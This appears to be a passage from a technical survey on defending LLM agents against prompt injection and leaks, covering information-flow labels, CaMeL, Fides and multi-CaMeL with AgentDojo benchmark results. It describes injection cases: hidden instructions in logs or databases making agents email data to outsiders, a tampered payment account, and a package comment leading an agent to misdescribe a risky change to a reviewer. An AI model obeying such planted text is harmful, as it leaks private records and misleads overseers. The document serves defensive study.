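Yang and colleagues' 544 scenarios partly cover alternative plans, because they record whether an agent chose a more powerful tool than it needed. Zhou and Zhang propose a broader benchmark that gives each task an explicit grant and independent rules for checking its effects, so any plan that follows the rules could pass. The benchmark would also change grants and cause timeouts during the work, and count permitted plans that the controls wrongly block.

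### How two permissions become a leak

Suppose the payments test log contains customer records. The agent is allowed to read the log and write a pull request description. A contractor can read pull requests in payments but isn't allowed to see customer records. If the agent quotes a failing record in the description, the contractor can read that record. An assistant that is allowed to read a record and send mail can cause the same kind of leak.

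The agent has used two valid permissions, each of which would pass the acceptance test on its own. A capability to open a pull request limits which repository and branches the agent can use, but not where the text in the description comes from. Zhou and Zhang make the general point that permission to read a document doesn't have to include permission to pass it on.

Information-flow control addresses this by labeling data and checking the labels before the data leaves. The Trust Ratchet also acts after a sensitive read, but it restricts the whole task, whereas labels can restrict individual pieces of data.

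In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), one kind of label lists the people who may read a piece of data. If the agent combines $x$ and $y$ to make $z$, only people who may read both can read the result:

$$\mathrm{readers}(z) = \mathrm{readers}(x) \cap \mathrm{readers}(y)$$

Suppose the developer and the reviewer may read both the test log and the source code, while the support team may read only the log and the contractor only the code. Only the developer and the reviewer may read a description based on both, so the system should refuse to post it where the contractor can read it.

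A second label records whether data is trusted. As in Rajani and colleagues' proposal, anything made from untrusted data is also untrusted, so a policy can prevent a stranger's text from causing the agent to send mail or make a payment.

### CaMeL

Such tracking is hard to apply to a language model, whose output may depend on anything it has read. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), deals with this by using two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes the original design. For the payments pull request, it would work like this:

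1. A planning model receives the developer's request but not the test log. It writes a short program that reads the log, summarises the failure and posts the summary.
2. An interpreter runs the program and labels the log with its source and permitted readers.
3. A second model, which has no tools, summarises the log. The interpreter stores the summary as a variable with the log's labels.
4. Before posting the summary, the interpreter checks the labels against the policy.

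An instruction hidden in the log can't add a step that emails the customer records, because the planning model never receives the log. It might distort the summary, but the label check still applies to the result.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. Ma and colleagues confirmed the first claim but not the second. They used the original code and policies with five models:

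| Model | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Rewritten attacks that succeeded without a defence | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| **DeepSeek V4 Flash** | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

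CaMeL lowered task completion by 25 to 51 percentage points. It gave Claude Haiku 4.5 very little extra protection, because the model already resisted almost all of these attacks. Larger models may write better programs, which would make the drop in task completion smaller. Ma and some of the same colleagues also developed ROPE, a rival defence in the comparison, so an independent replication would be useful.

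CaMeL also needs policies written for each set of tools, so Ma and colleagues didn't test it on AgentDyn. They note that AgentDyn's developers recorded zero successful attacks with CaMeL there, but also zero completed tasks.

### Fides

CaMeL has difficulty when the next step depends on what the agent reads, as when a user asks it to check three emails and add a calendar event if one requests a meeting. Fides, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose each step as it works. It hides untrusted text in variables and gives the planning model only the variables' names.

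The planning model can use a separate model without tools to check whether the emails contain a meeting request, and restrict that model's answer to "yes" or "no". The planning model can then act on the answer without reading the emails. A one-word answer leaves little room for an injected instruction, but Zhou and Zhang point out that it can still cause harm. If the question is whether a confidential draft may go to an outside company, a false "yes" releases it. The system therefore also has to check whether the source of the answer has the authority to make that decision.

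Costa and colleagues tested Fides on all four AgentDojo suites with GPT-4o, averaging the results over five runs. After they checked the benchmark's scoring by hand, they counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against Fides without its policy checks, and none with them. The task completion rates without an attack were:

| Suite | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | Fides with policy checks |
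|---|---|---|---|
| **Office work** | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| **Travel** | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| **Banking** | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| **Slack** | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The paper emphasises that Fides completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent under the same policies. However, it completed 34 points fewer than the unprotected agent. The reasoning model o1 used the variables more reliably and raised Fides's advantage over the ordinary agent under the policies to 16 points.

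Labelling was also easier in the test than it would be for a company, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. No attacks succeeded, which shows that the checks work when the labels are correct, but not that a company would label its own data correctly.

### When labelled data crosses a boundary

Labels can also get lost when one agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The main agent treated the result as untrusted but pasted it into its request to the third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email.

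Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data separately, so the receiving agent's planning model gets only the instructions. On MultiAgentDojo, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The gain over CaMeL on each agent is small, so the applicants example is better evidence of the flaw. These tests ran without security policies, so they covered attacks that add steps to a plan but not leaks through permitted steps.

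Peters-Gill and colleagues also report that ordinary CaMeL stopped a different attack, OMNI-Leak, in all five trials. With so few trials, the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the failure rate is 45 percent. CaMeL's design is a stronger argument than these trials, because the attack needs to add a database call that the planning model never wrote.

Agents that serve several people have a similar problem. Silverlock describes an agent that works for both Alice and Bob, when only Alice may see revenue figures. If the agent saves an answer containing those figures for Alice and reuses it for Bob, it leaks them. The system has to keep the label with the saved answer and check it again for each reader. According to Silverlock, no widely used system is known to do this from retrieval to delivery.

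### Harm within the permitted limits

Correct labels don't stop every harmful use of valid permissions. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, and an attacker has changed the account number. The agent needs permission to make payments, and the user told it to get the account number from that file. A policy that forbids payments based on untrusted files stops the attack, but it also blocks payment of genuine bills in those files. Many of the banking tasks that Fides failed involved payments like this, and Costa and colleagues consider those failures correct. A company could let the agent pay only accounts on a trusted list of suppliers, but someone has to keep that list accurate.

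An attacker may also succeed just by changing some text. In the payments task, a comment in a package might lead the agent to describe a risky change as a formatting fix. The agent posts this description in the right place for the right readers, and the reviewer relies on it to approve the change. The reviewer should therefore read the code itself rather than rely on the agent's description.

The policy can be wrong too. Under AgentDojo's scoring, three attacks still succeeded against Fides with its checks on. Costa and colleagues excluded cases that their policy allowed, such as Slack messages without links or confidential data. That is reasonable for testing whether the system follows its policy, but a company that doesn't want strangers to trigger any Slack messages would count those cases as failures. A script that takes its list of forbidden effects from the policy would miss the same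 mistake, so the owners of the repositories and databases should write that list separately.

Finally, even a low failure rate may be too high if the harm is permanent. Sixty clean tests can't rule out a failure rate of 5 percent, or about 50 failures in 1,000 tasks. The company could probably tolerate 50 badly written pull requests, because a reviewer can reject them, but it couldn't accept the same risk of publishing customer records or deleting its only copy of a database. For actions like these, it should follow Parkinson and colleagues' advice on irreversible harm and either forbid the action or require approval for each use. It should also keep backups under a credential that no agent can obtain, and test that it can restore them.
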